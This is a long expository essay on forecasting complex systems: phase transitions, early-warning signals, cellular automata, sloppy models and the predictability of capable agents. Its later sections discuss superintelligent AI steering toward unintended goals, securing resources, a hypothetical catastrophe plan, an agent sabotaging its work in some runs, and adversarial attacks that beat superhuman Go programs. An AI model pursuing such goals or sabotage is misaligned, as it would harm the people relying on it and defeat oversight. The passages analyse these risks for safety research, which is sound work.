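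The critical temperature is not universal. Nickel loses its magnetization at about 355 °C and iron at about 770 °C, although the two have nearly the same exponents. A forecaster can use universality to predict how a quantity will change near a threshold if the system belongs to a known class, but needs measurements or a detailed model to locate the threshold.

### Finite systems

Strictly speaking, only an infinite system has a phase transition. As Hagstrom and Levin point out, the averages of a finite system in equilibrium always change smoothly with temperature, because the probability of each state does. In the Curie-Weiss model, the range of t over which the transition is blurred shrinks roughly as 1/√N, from about 10 percent of the critical temperature for 100 spins to 0.1 percent for a million. For 10²² spins it is about one part in a hundred billion, which is too narrow to detect with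 any thermometer.

The sign of a small magnet's magnetization isn't permanent either. To go from +0.53 to −0.53 at t = 0.9, the magnet has to pass through states near m = 0, which are less probable. With 100 spins, these states are still about half as probable as the magnetized ones, so the magnet reverses often. With 10,000 spins, they are less probable by a factor of about 10³⁵, so nobody will see a reversal, and the magnet is not ergodic in practice.

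### First-order transitions

Below the critical temperature, the equilibrium value of m jumps when the field h changes sign. At t = 0.9, the state near m = −0.53 is more stable when h is slightly negative, and the state near m = +0.53 is more stable when h is slightly positive. If m always took its equilibrium value, it would jump from one state to the other as h crossed zero. A transition in which the order parameter jumps is called first-order.

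Fields use the term "critical transition" differently. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) separates the critical transitions of physics, which are often continuous, from changes that are merely abrupt, large or fast. Ecologists usually mean a sudden jump by the term. An abrupt shift, such as a neural network's rapid gain of a skill during training, may be a phase transition of either kind or neither.

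Freezing is first-order, yet clean water can stay liquid well below 0 °C, and very small droplets can do so down to about −38 °C. Supercooled water is metastable, which means that it is stable against small disturbances although another state, ice, has a lower free energy. To freeze, it first needs a small crystal, and the formation of that crystal is called nucleation. A crystal of radius r changes the free energy by

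ΔF = 4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³g,

where γ is the cost of each unit of surface between ice and water, and g is the gain from each unit of volume that freezes. In a small crystal the surface matters more, so the crystal usually melts again. Beyond the radius 2γ/g, further growth lowers the free energy and the crystal spreads through the water. The barrier to reaching that size is 16πγ³/(3g²). Since g is roughly proportional to the number of degrees below zero, cooling the water twice as far reduces the barrier to a quarter.

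The average wait for a large enough crystal grows exponentially with the barrier, measured in units of a molecule's thermal energy. Suppose the barrier at −15 °C is 80 units and the average wait is a year. Cooling the water one more degree lowers the barrier to about 70 units and the wait to about half an hour. Someone who had cooled the water one degree at a time would have seen it stay liquid for fifteen steps, but this would be almost no evidence about the sixteenth. Their record would not show the small crystals that formed and melted along the way. Ice can also form more easily on a speck of dust, so two bottles with the same temperature history may freeze at quite different times.

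The return path is different. Ice melts at 0 °C, so water at −10 °C may be liquid or solid depending on its past. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. In the Curie-Weiss model at t = 0.9, ignoring random fluctuations, a magnetization m that starts near +0.53 stays positive until the field reaches −0.0215. By then m has fallen to 0.32, and it drops abruptly to −0.59. Returning the field to zero doesn't undo the change, because the field must rise above +0.0215 to do that. *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems* gives a possible example, the cod of the Northwest Atlantic. Their stocks collapsed in the 1990s and have shown few signs of recovery in the 30 years since fishing stopped.

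Hagstrom and Levin stress that nothing special happens to a system's fluctuations as it passes the point where the other state becomes more stable. The valley that holds the system keeps its shape, and only the relative depth of the other valley changes. If the system stays in its valley until that valley disappears, at what physicists call the spinodal point, the valley flattens beforehand and the fluctuations grow as they do near a critical point. But water normally freezes long before that, because a random fluctuation carries it over the remaining barrier.

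### Early warnings

A flatter valley also means a slower recovery from disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. If the spins of the Curie-Weiss model respond to the current m once per step, each step multiplies a small deviation by about 1/t. The deviation halves in about 7 steps at t = 1.1 and in about 70 at t = 1.01.

Slow recovery should be visible from outside, since the effects of old disturbances remain when new ones arrive. In the simplest model, each deviation from equilibrium is φ times the previous one plus a random disturbance of variance σ². The correlation between successive values, called the autocorrelation, is φ, and the variance of the deviations is σ²/(1 − φ²). As φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.99, the variance rises from 1.3σ² to 5.3σ² and then to 50σ². Many researchers hope to use rising variance and autocorrelation as warnings for lakes, fisheries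 or climates whose mechanisms nobody fully understands.

The theory applies only when a control parameter changes slowly, disturbances are small, and the valley flattens until it vanishes. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes three kinds of abrupt shift that don't meet these conditions. In the first, random fluctuations push a system over a barrier that still exists, as in supercooled water. In the second, conditions change faster than the system can follow, even though it would have been stable under slow change. In the third, a single shock, such as a huge forest fire, moves the system straight into another state.

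In some systems the valley narrows before a transition instead of flattening, so recovery speeds up and the variance falls. Sornette therefore goes too far in describing early-warning signals as universal. He himself notes that volatility was often stable or falling before great financial crashes, although growth accelerated and assets moved increasingly together. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) adds that in systems with several interacting variables, the usual signs may appear only very close to the threshold.

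Warnings can also be false, because the variance rises when the disturbances become stronger, even if the system is no less stable. And a correct warning may come before a gentle, reversible change, because continuous transitions produce the same signs as the approach to a spinodal point.

The best evidence for the warnings comes from controlled experiments. Budding yeast cells cooperate in breaking down sugar, so a dense population can survive where a sparse one would die out. Researchers repeatedly diluted the yeast. In *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, the population was stable at a dilution factor of 1,400 and died out at 1,600, and the threshold estimated from a fitted model was about 1,505. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* uses data from similar experiments to verify predictions about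 the indicators. Even in controlled experiments, a population near the threshold recovers so slowly that researchers have to watch it longer to learn whether it is stable.

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tried the method on a whole lake. They added 42 largemouth bass to the 39 adults already there, in three batches over two summers, so that predators would gradually take over a food web dominated by small fish. They used a neighboring lake for comparison. In the altered lake, chlorophyll (a measure of algae) became more variable and its recovery rate fell close to zero more than a year before the transition ended. The transition was already under way, so the experiment doesn't show that a manager could have acted in time to prevent it. Carpenter and colleagues also describe their conditions as ideal, with slow change, frequent measurements and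 a comparison lake.

Knowing the mechanism also helps. Hagstrom and Levin simulated a bundle of fibers that share a load. When one fiber breaks, the others carry more and may break too, and the theory gives a formula for how the average size of these avalanches grows before the whole bundle fails. In their simulation the bundle failed at time 0.25. With data up to time 0.1, a model with no failure fitted better than a model based on this formula. From 0.15 onward the failure model fitted better, and its estimate of the failure time improved quickly with more data. However, they had supplied the right formula, and nobody has one for most ecosystems.

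Results from ordinary monitoring data are much worse. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) reports a large test by Burthe and colleagues in which true positives made up only 9 percent of the results for variance and 13 percent for autocorrelation, while about half were false positives. One reason may be that many shifts in nature are not critical transitions in the ecologists' sense. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) examined plant and animal plankton in nine lakes, 18 cases in all, and classified only four as critical transitions. Most indicators predicted no better than chance. A machine-learning model recognized 92 percent of the transitions in monthly data but raised an alarm in 80 percent of the cases without a transition.

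*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) studied ten bee hives, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. Standard models of a bee colony predict critical slowing down before a collapse, but in simulations its signs, rising variance and autocorrelation, became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days, far longer than a season. In the real hives, variance and autocorrelation often rose before a collapse, but they rose in healthy hives too. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of collapsing from healthy hives, variance scored 0.32 with daily temperatures and 0.53 with readings every 20 minutes, while autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A falling average temperature did slightly better, scoring 0.57 with daily temperatures and 0.66 with the 20-minute readings,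 but ten hives are too few to settle how useful it is.

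## Cellular automata: no shortcut to the details, but rules for the large scale

The details of a cellular automaton can be very hard to predict, even though its exact rule fits on one line and nothing random disturbs it. Nobody has an exact rule for a lake or a beehive, so a failed forecast of one may only mean that the forecaster had the wrong model.

The simplest kind, an elementary cellular automaton, is a row of cells that are each white (0) or black (1). All the cells update at once, and each cell's new color depends only on its own color and those of its two neighbors. A rule gives the new color for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. A rule's number is its results for 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001 and 000, in that order, read as a binary number. Rule 30, for example, is 00011110. From a single black cell it produces 111, then 11001,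 then 1101111.

Some rules have shortcuts. Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbors was black at the previous step. Starting from one black cell, this produces a pattern of nested triangles, but a formula gives the color of any cell directly. For the cell x places to the right of the start after t steps, let k = (t + x)/2. The cell is black if k is a whole number and, in binary, t has a 1 everywhere that k does. To find a cell's color at the millionth step, you compare 20 binary digits instead of running the rule a million times.

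The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who began a systematic study of these rules in the early 1980s, calls a system computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after t steps drastically faster than running it step by step. He sorted automata into four classes: those that settle into a fixed state, those that repeat or form nested patterns, those that look random, and those with small structures that move and collide. He conjectured that most automata in the last two classes are irreducible. According to Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, he also suggested that irreducible systems in nature are why complex systems are so hard to model.

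Irreducibility is difficult to prove. The middle column of rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1 and looks like a series of coin tosses. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reported that it does not become periodic in the first billion steps, and offered a prize for settling whether it ever does. By October 2026 nobody had a proof, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about the problem. Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest* lists another prize question, whether finding the nth cell of the column takes effort at least proportional to n. A proof that it does would in effect show that rule 30, Wolfram's favorite example, is irreducible.

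Mathematicians know more about rule 110, whose moving structures can carry out any computation that a computer can. Whether a given starting row will ever lead to a given pattern is therefore undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Israeli and Goldenfeld count rule 110 as irreducible for this reason. But undecidability concerns an unlimited future and all possible starting rows, so some cases can still be easy to predict. An all-white row, for example, stays white.

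### Blocks that follow their own rule

Physicists rarely want to know every detail of a system, so Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for groups of cells that obey a simpler rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, give the full method:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Run the rule for N steps on every possible set of three neighboring blocks, and record what the middle block becomes. Nothing outside the three blocks can affect it in that time.
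3. Choose a projection, which assigns one coarse value to each possible block.
4. Check that any two sets of three blocks with the same coarse values lead to middle blocks with the same coarse value.

If the check succeeds, the coarse values follow a closed, exact law that is itself a cellular automaton. Evolving the cells and then projecting them gives the same result as projecting first and then evolving. If the check fails, one tries another projection or block size. The number of projections onto two colors grows quickly with block size, from 14 for blocks of two to 65,534 for blocks of four and about four billion for blocks of five, excluding the two that give every block the same value.

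Rule 128 is a small example. A cell becomes black exactly when it and both its neighbors were black, so after two steps it is black exactly when the five cells centered on it were. We can group the cells into blocks of two and treat each block as a coarse cell, which is black if both its cells are. If the cells in three neighboring blocks are numbered 1 to 6, then after two steps cell 3 is black exactly when cells 1 to 5 were, and cell 4 exactly when cells 2 to 6 were. The middle coarse cell is therefore black after two steps exactly when all six cells were black. This means all three coarse cells were black, so the coarse cells also follow rule 128, with one coarse step for every two original steps.

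Prediction fails under a different projection, which makes a coarse cell black if at least one of its cells is black. The rows 01 11 11 and 10 11 11 both become three black coarse cells. After two steps, the middle block is 01 in the first case and 00 in the second, so the middle coarse cell is black in one and white in the other. Someone who sees only the initial coarse row can't tell which will happen.

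### What the coarse rules keep

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a working projection for 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four classes. The number alone isn't very informative, because a projection can succeed by throwing away everything of interest.

Rule 184 is a simple model of single-lane traffic. Each black cell is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. If we group the cells into blocks of two and record only whether each block holds zero, one or two cars, the coarse rule still tracks empty road, flowing traffic and jams. It loses only the position of a single car within its block, which few people studying traffic would need.

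The result for rule 146 is less useful. If a coarse cell is black when all three cells of its block are black, the coarse row obeys rule 128 exactly, so large black areas shrink steadily from their edges. But from a random start, the coarse row soon becomes almost entirely white, while the detailed pattern still looks random. One coarse cell in eight is black at first. After three steps, a coarse cell is black only if nine neighboring cells all began black, which happens in one case out of 512. After six steps, the figure is one in 32,768.

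For rule 110, Israeli and Goldenfeld found two kinds of projection. The first merges blocks that have the same long-run effects. With blocks of six cells, two of the 64 possible blocks can be merged, which leaves 63 coarse values. With blocks of 12, 1,131 of the 4,096 values can be dropped. These coarse rules keep all the information that affects long-run behavior, so they are as hard to predict as rule 110. The second kind reduces rule 110 to rule 0, under which every cell turns white at the first step. It makes a coarse cell black if its block is 01010 and white otherwise, and it works because rule 110 never produces 01010.

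One can check this by working backward. Rule 110 gives 0 only below 111, 100 and 000, so the five cells above 010 must be 11100. The next result is 1, so the sixth cell must be 1, which makes the row above 111001. Depending on the seventh cell, the last three cells above are then 010 or 011, and both give 1 instead of the required 0.

Israeli and Goldenfeld concede that this example may seem trivial. They looked for a better one in a 14-color automaton by Albert and Culik that can imitate every other automaton. It reduces to a four-color rule that records three types of lasting structure and never changes a coarse cell. This rule is more informative, but only about the parts of the pattern that stay in place. The reduction also depends on how Israeli and Goldenfeld filled gaps in Albert and Culik's design. Where the design specified no result, they let the cell keep its color.

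The 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain are 30, 45, 106 and 154, with their mirror images and color-swapped versions. They suspect that larger blocks would work, but they lacked the computing power to try them. The table for blocks of four contains 16,384 binary digits, all of which follow from the eight digits of the original rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that such a regular table leaves little room for complexity at large scales. In support of this, about a third of the 256 rules have a working two-color projection for blocks of two, compared with about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-color automata.

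Part of their further evidence is that impossible blocks, such as 01010, become more common as blocks get longer. But this cannot help with the 16 resistant rules, because no block is impossible under them. Under rules 30 and 45, changing the leftmost of the three cells above a new cell always changes the new cell's value, and the same is true of the rightmost cell under rules 106 and 154. One can therefore always construct a row that leads to any given block. If these rules have a coarse description, it has to come from some other kind of projection.

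### Stiff and sloppy parameters

A forecaster often knows the general form of a detailed model but not its parameter values. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) studies how much those values matter at large scales. It calls a combination of parameters stiff if a small change in it clearly alters the observations, and sloppy if even a large change barely alters them.

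To measure this they used the Fisher information matrix, whose entries are

gᵢⱼ = ⟨(∂ log P/∂θᵢ)(∂ log P/∂θⱼ)⟩,

where P is the probability that the model gives to an observation, the θs are its parameters, and the angle brackets mean an average over observations. The eigenvectors of this matrix are combinations of parameters. The smaller a combination's eigenvalue, the more data one needs to measure it: an eigenvalue ten billion times smaller means ten billion times as much data.

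The first model describes particles that hop along a line. Its seven parameters are the chances that a particle stays put or moves one, two or three sites to either side. After one step, the particles' positions reveal all seven equally well. After many steps, three combinations of them matter most: the rate at which particles appear or disappear, their average drift, and how fast they spread out.

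Suppose that at each step, particles of type A move one site left or right with probability 0.4 each and otherwise stay. Particles of type B move one site with probability 0.2 each way, two sites with probability 0.05 each way, and otherwise stay. After one step, 20 percent of the A particles and 50 percent of the B particles are at the starting point. But neither type drifts, and both have a variance of 0.8 per step, so after 500 steps both form nearly the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20 sites and about 2 percent of each type at the starting point. The differences between the two movement rules have almost no effect by then because each position is a sum of many independent moves.

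Machta and colleagues also studied an Ising model of 64 by 64 spins at its critical temperature, with 13 parameters: an external field and 12 forces between nearby spins. When all the spins were visible, two combinations of these parameters, corresponding to the temperature and the field, were already much easier to measure than the rest. As the team hid half of the spins, then half of those remaining, and so on, these two stayed easy to measure while the other eleven became harder. The same two also grow under renormalization.

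Whether a model is sloppy depends on what one wants to predict. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, point out that the Ising model is sloppy only when one is interested solely in long distances and times. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, say that a model with many poorly known parameters can still predict well, but only if its predictions depend on the same stiff combinations of parameters as the data.

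The hopping particles show how this can go wrong. If there is a trap on one site, an A particle can't get past without landing on it, but a B particle sometimes jumps over it. Someone who had only watched the particles spread for 500 steps would have almost no way to predict this difference, because the spread barely reveals the chance of a two-site jump.

Similarly, in biology, Transtrum and colleagues describe a model of signals inside cells that researchers reduced from 48 parameters to 12 while keeping its fit to the data and its original predictions. But *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (2016) reports that a model of the same signaling pathway, though adequate for several experiments, lacked mechanisms that mattered under the conditions another group proposed.

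### The irreducibility argument about AI

The forum argument for coarse models of advanced AI relies on irreducibility. In an ecosystem, nobody can list in advance which features of the surroundings will matter, the parts interact in complicated ways, and organisms create new conditions. An AI agent acting in the world is similar, so the agent and its environment together are plausibly irreducible. If so, even complete data about the network's internals would give no shortcut to predicting its exact behavior. The argument's author therefore doubts that explaining large networks in fine detail will lead to a reliable safety plan. He or she instead suggests simple measures based on game theory, such as limiting the actions open to an AI, but acknowledges that coarse models usually predict only the direction or general shape of an effect.

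It is plausible that there is no shortcut to predicting an AI agent's behavior in detail, but nobody has proved it. Showing that an agent can carry out any computation wouldn't be enough, since the cellular automaton rule 110 can too, and it is still easy to predict from some starting rows.

The argument also combines two different obstacles to prediction, irreducibility and not knowing the environment. Developers who know the environment can predict even an irreducible agent by running a copy of it in advance, as they do in tests. Without that knowledge, a reducible system may be just as hard to predict as an irreducible one. For example, someone who doesn't know the starting row can't use the formula for rule 90. Much of the difficulty with AI agents in the open world probably comes from not knowing the environment.

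Israeli and Goldenfeld's results support the author's hope for coarse models but not the pessimism about details. We can prove that 01010 never appears after the starting row by working through rule 110 itself, but not by watching it run, however long we watch. If 01010 stood for a catastrophic action, we could therefore rule that action out at every later step, from any starting row, without being able to predict the rest of the pattern.

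Such facts are probably harder to find in a neural network. An elementary automaton applies the same eight-digit rule everywhere, while a large network has billions of weights that differ from one connection to the next. Israeli and Goldenfeld's argument for simplicity at large scales depends on the rule being short, and they limit their conclusion to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules.

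Machta and colleagues include a neural network among their examples of models with a few stiff parameter combinations and many sloppy ones. This makes it more plausible that we can predict some of a network's behavior without knowing most of its weights. But an agent's record on familiar tasks may be as poor a guide to its behavior in a new situation as 500 steps of spreading are to which particles can jump over a trap.

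## A stronger chess player: predicting the result but not the moves

An amateur who plays against a strong chess program can rarely guess its next move but can be almost certain of losing. This forecast comes from knowing that the program chooses its moves to win and is good at doing so. Forecasts about a gas instead come from averaging over many parts, which isn't possible in a game with only two players.

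The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this situation in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Suppose Garry Kasparov plays a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves, so he would guess the same move for either of them in any position. He still expects Kasparov to win, so his belief about Kasparov's skill is a belief about how the game will end. In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict each turn the friend will make, but he knows they will arrive at the airport wherever in the city they start. To know this, he only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

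Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of knowledge after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that nobody could write the story he was attempting about a character of superhuman intelligence. As a program becomes more capable, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Tic-tac-toe is an exception because perfect play is so simple that no player can improve on it. Someone with a copy of a chess program can also learn its next move by running it, so the uncertainty depends on the observer's resources as well as on the program.

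Arbital also describes an opponent called RandomBlue. In each position, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to do far better against RandomBlue. This is because a move you thought unlikely probably has a strength you missed if Deep Blue makes it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

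Chess players make such forecasts with Elo ratings, numbers that rise after good results and fall after bad ones. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. For a gap of 400 points this is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. In 100 games the stronger player might win 85, draw 12 and lose 3. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the chess program Stockfish a rating of 3700 and puts the human record at 2882, which implies odds of about 110 to 1.

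A rating summarizes past results and contains no information about any particular move. Because each player's rating is a single number, whenever A is likely to beat B and B is likely to beat C, the formula predicts that A is even more likely to beat C.

### One move at a time or the whole game at once

A post on an AI forum calls a chess game the opposite of an ideal gas and explains the contrast with two kinds of belief. A one-step belief, P₁, gives the probability of each possible next move. A long-range belief, Pₙ, gives the probability of each possible sequence of n moves. One can roll one-step beliefs forward by multiplying them:

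Pₙ(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P₁(x₁) × P₁(x₂ | x₁) × … × P₁(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". One can also sum a long-range belief back to the next move, by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that begin with it:

P₁(x₁) = Σ Pₙ(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), summed over all possible x₂, …, xₙ.

For an observer with unlimited computing power, the two kinds of belief would always agree. For anyone else they can conflict.

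Suppose the drive to the airport has 20 intersections with three options at each, and that 1,000 of the 3.5 billion possible routes end at the airport. A passenger who doesn't know the city can reasonably give each option a probability of one third. Together, these probabilities imply a chance of about one in 3.5 million of reaching the airport, although the passenger is nearly certain of getting there. The passenger also can't work backward from that near-certainty to predict the next turn without a map showing which routes lead to the airport. In chess, with about 30 legal moves per turn and 80 turns left, the same calculation would require summing over about 10¹¹⁸ possible sequences of moves.

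Predicting a driver's route one turn at a time goes wrong because it treats each turn as a separate guess, when the driver chooses all of them to reach the same place. Forecasting the destination depends on the turns being related in this way, whereas correlations between the parts of a gas make its averages less reliable.

Physicists know almost exactly how two gas molecules collide, and a simulation that applied this rule step by step would predict the molecules' positions better than statistical mechanics does. They use statistical mechanics because nobody can run the simulation for long enough. In chess, by contrast, the observer's belief about who will win contains information that their beliefs about each next move lack.

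A physicist objected in the comments that a simulation and a statistical distribution contain different kinds of information, since a simulation follows a single history while the distribution gives the odds of finding the gas in each state. Calculating the distribution also takes a great deal of computation, even for a molecule of a few atoms. Another commenter pointed out that someone with the source code of both chess players could simulate the game and predict its result more accurately than from the ratings. On that view, the contrast comes from our ignorance of how the players work, and we would call something intelligent only while we lacked a detailed model of it.

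The most serious objection is that the analogy compares different kinds of prediction, the exact microstate of the gas and only the winner of the chess game. The post's author agreed that this makes the analogy imperfect. The long-range model of the gas is also excellent at predicting pressure, so both systems allow good coarse forecasts, but the forecasts have different sources. In principle, one could derive the pressure from the rule for collisions without assuming that the gas has a goal. But an observer who can't tell good moves from bad ones can't derive Kasparov's win from guesses about his moves, and has to know that he is trying to win.

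### What a forecast based on steering requires

Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* doubted that there was anything to explain. One commenter noted that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom of the machine, though nobody can calculate its path and nobody thinks gravity is intelligent. Others answered that you can predict where the ball ends up from the odds of each bounce. Gravity also never moves water uphill so that it can flow further down later, whereas a driver will head away from the airport to reach a highway that leads there.

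Another commenter compared the driver to a thermostat and argued that this isn't mysterious, because every control system behaves this way. That seems right, and it explains why steering works without averaging or weak coupling. Suppose the wind pushes a boat sideways by a random amount each minute, typically one meter. Without corrections, the boat is typically 10 meters off course after 100 minutes and 100 meters off after 10,000. If the helmsman removes half of the deviation every minute, the boat typically stays within about 1.2 meters of its course, however long the trip lasts. This doesn't rely on averaging, since there is only one boat, or on weak coupling, since each correction depends on everything that has happened so far.

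Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this reasoning to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human intelligence. In *Resources for Introduction*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish hard calls from easy calls. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, gives the example of Stockfish, whose next move is a hard call but whose victory over a human is an easy one. They argue that as an AI gets smarter, its exact actions likewise become harder to predict, while it becomes easier to predict that it will get what it is steering toward.

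The rules of chess fix the player's goal, but nothing comparable fixes an AI's goal, as Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*. Two minds that are very good at predicting the weather will agree about tomorrow, because they are predicting the same thing, but two equally skilled generals can fight for opposite sides. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a reason for alarm, since making an AI more capable doesn't direct it toward what people want. It also makes the easy call conditional, because we can predict only that the AI will probably reach its goal, whatever that is.

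Arbital describes two ways to make forecasts without knowing an agent's goal in advance. One is to infer the goal from the results of the agent's earlier actions, but several goals can fit the same results. A driver who has taken every passenger to the airport may want them to catch their flights or may only want the fare, and these goals lead to different actions when a passenger can't pay. The other way is to predict that the agent will do things that are useful for almost any goal. We could recognize power cables in an alien machine without knowing what the machine was for, and we might expect a capable agent to secure energy whatever it wanted. These forecasts are less specific, and they still require the agent to pursue some goal consistently.

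The agent must also be capable enough for its situation. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program trained entirely by self-play, has an estimated rating of about 3500. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* calculates that it would play at about 1500 without its queen and should then lose reliably to a grandmaster rated 2500. Nobody had tested this, and such estimates can be wrong if a program can learn to play with the handicap. Developers later built LeelaQueenOdds to play without its queen, and at those odds it is much stronger than Stockfish, which was not designed for them.

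### What chaos prevents

Some situations are beyond any agent's control. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Almost everyone learns to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and computers have been better than people at chess since 1997, but in pinball no intelligence can plan more than a few bounces ahead.

AI Impacts calculates the limit on predicting a ball that bounces between three round disks of radius R, with a distance L between them. If the ball's path is off by a tiny distance e, it hits the curved surface at a slightly different angle, which changes its direction by at least 2e/R. By the time it reaches the next disk, the error has grown to at least 2Le/R. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ meters, becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and the ball may then miss the next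 disk. Aiming a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only about four bounces.

Good pinball players still do much better than bad ones. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, so it spends little time in the chaotic part of the board. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather: no one could control it with a single push, but someone might partly control it by adjusting the inputs every day. Chaos therefore rules out plans that depend on a long chain of unobserved effects, such as an AI's plan to say one odd sentence to a person and set off a precise series of events ending in catastrophe. It is a much weaker objection to the plans of an agent that can observe the results of its actions and correct them.

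Because people are bad at many things that are not chaotic, AI Impacts doesn't conclude that humans could keep up with a superintelligence. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* likewise argues that limits on prediction do little to cap what AI could achieve. Chaos still matters to a forecaster, because an agent that can't control some part of its surroundings can't make the outcome there predictable either.

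### Whether AI failures follow a goal

If an AI pursues the wrong goal consistently, someone who finds out the goal can predict its failures. If its failures are scattered, knowing a goal won't help. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind dominates. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error into two parts:

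error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and approaches 1 when the average answer is right but individual answers vary.

They tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning could mean the questions were harder, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although they were about as accurate.

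The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently.

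Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They point out that variance builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, as with the boat. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. An agent usually can't average real actions this way, because it can't undo one attempt before making the next.

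However, their measure doesn't quite settle the question about goals. Suppose an agent takes the same harmful action in a share p of its runs and acts correctly in the rest. With squared errors, which the team used for the programming tasks, bias² is proportional to p² and variance to p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is 1 − p. An agent that sabotages its work in one run out of 100 would score 0.99, even if it did so in the same way and for the same purpose each time. A high score therefore means that a failure often disappears when the model tries again, but the failure may still serve a goal. Hägele and colleagues also say that their tasks had well-specified objectives, and they worry that bias could come to dominate as models improve if developers train them on flawed objectives.

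### How superhuman Go programs lost

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, was far better than any human. To look for weaknesses in KataGo, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The adversary could query KataGo's network to find out how it would respond, but had no access to its weights.

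The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against a KataGo that did not search ahead, and training it took 0.13 percent as much compute as training KataGo. The team then blocked this trick and trained another adversary, which led KataGo to build a ring of stones and captured the ring because KataGo did not detect the threat in time. This adversary won more than 97 percent of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

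The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. Under the Elo formula, a score of 97 percent against KataGo would put it about 600 points above KataGo, which is far stronger than those amateurs. No set of ratings can fit the results among all three. KataGo's rating still predicted its results well against opponents who tried to play well, and those opponents rarely created the positions in which it blunders. KataGo also blunders very consistently in those positions. Without search, a version with the defense against early passing lost all 1,048 test games to the ring strategy. A failure can therefore be almost perfectly predictable even when it serves none of the system's goals.

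Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already added positions with such rings to its training, and the improved program defended well against the original adversary. But the team trained a new adversary that won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary exploited an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version, though KataGo was examining far fewer positions per move.

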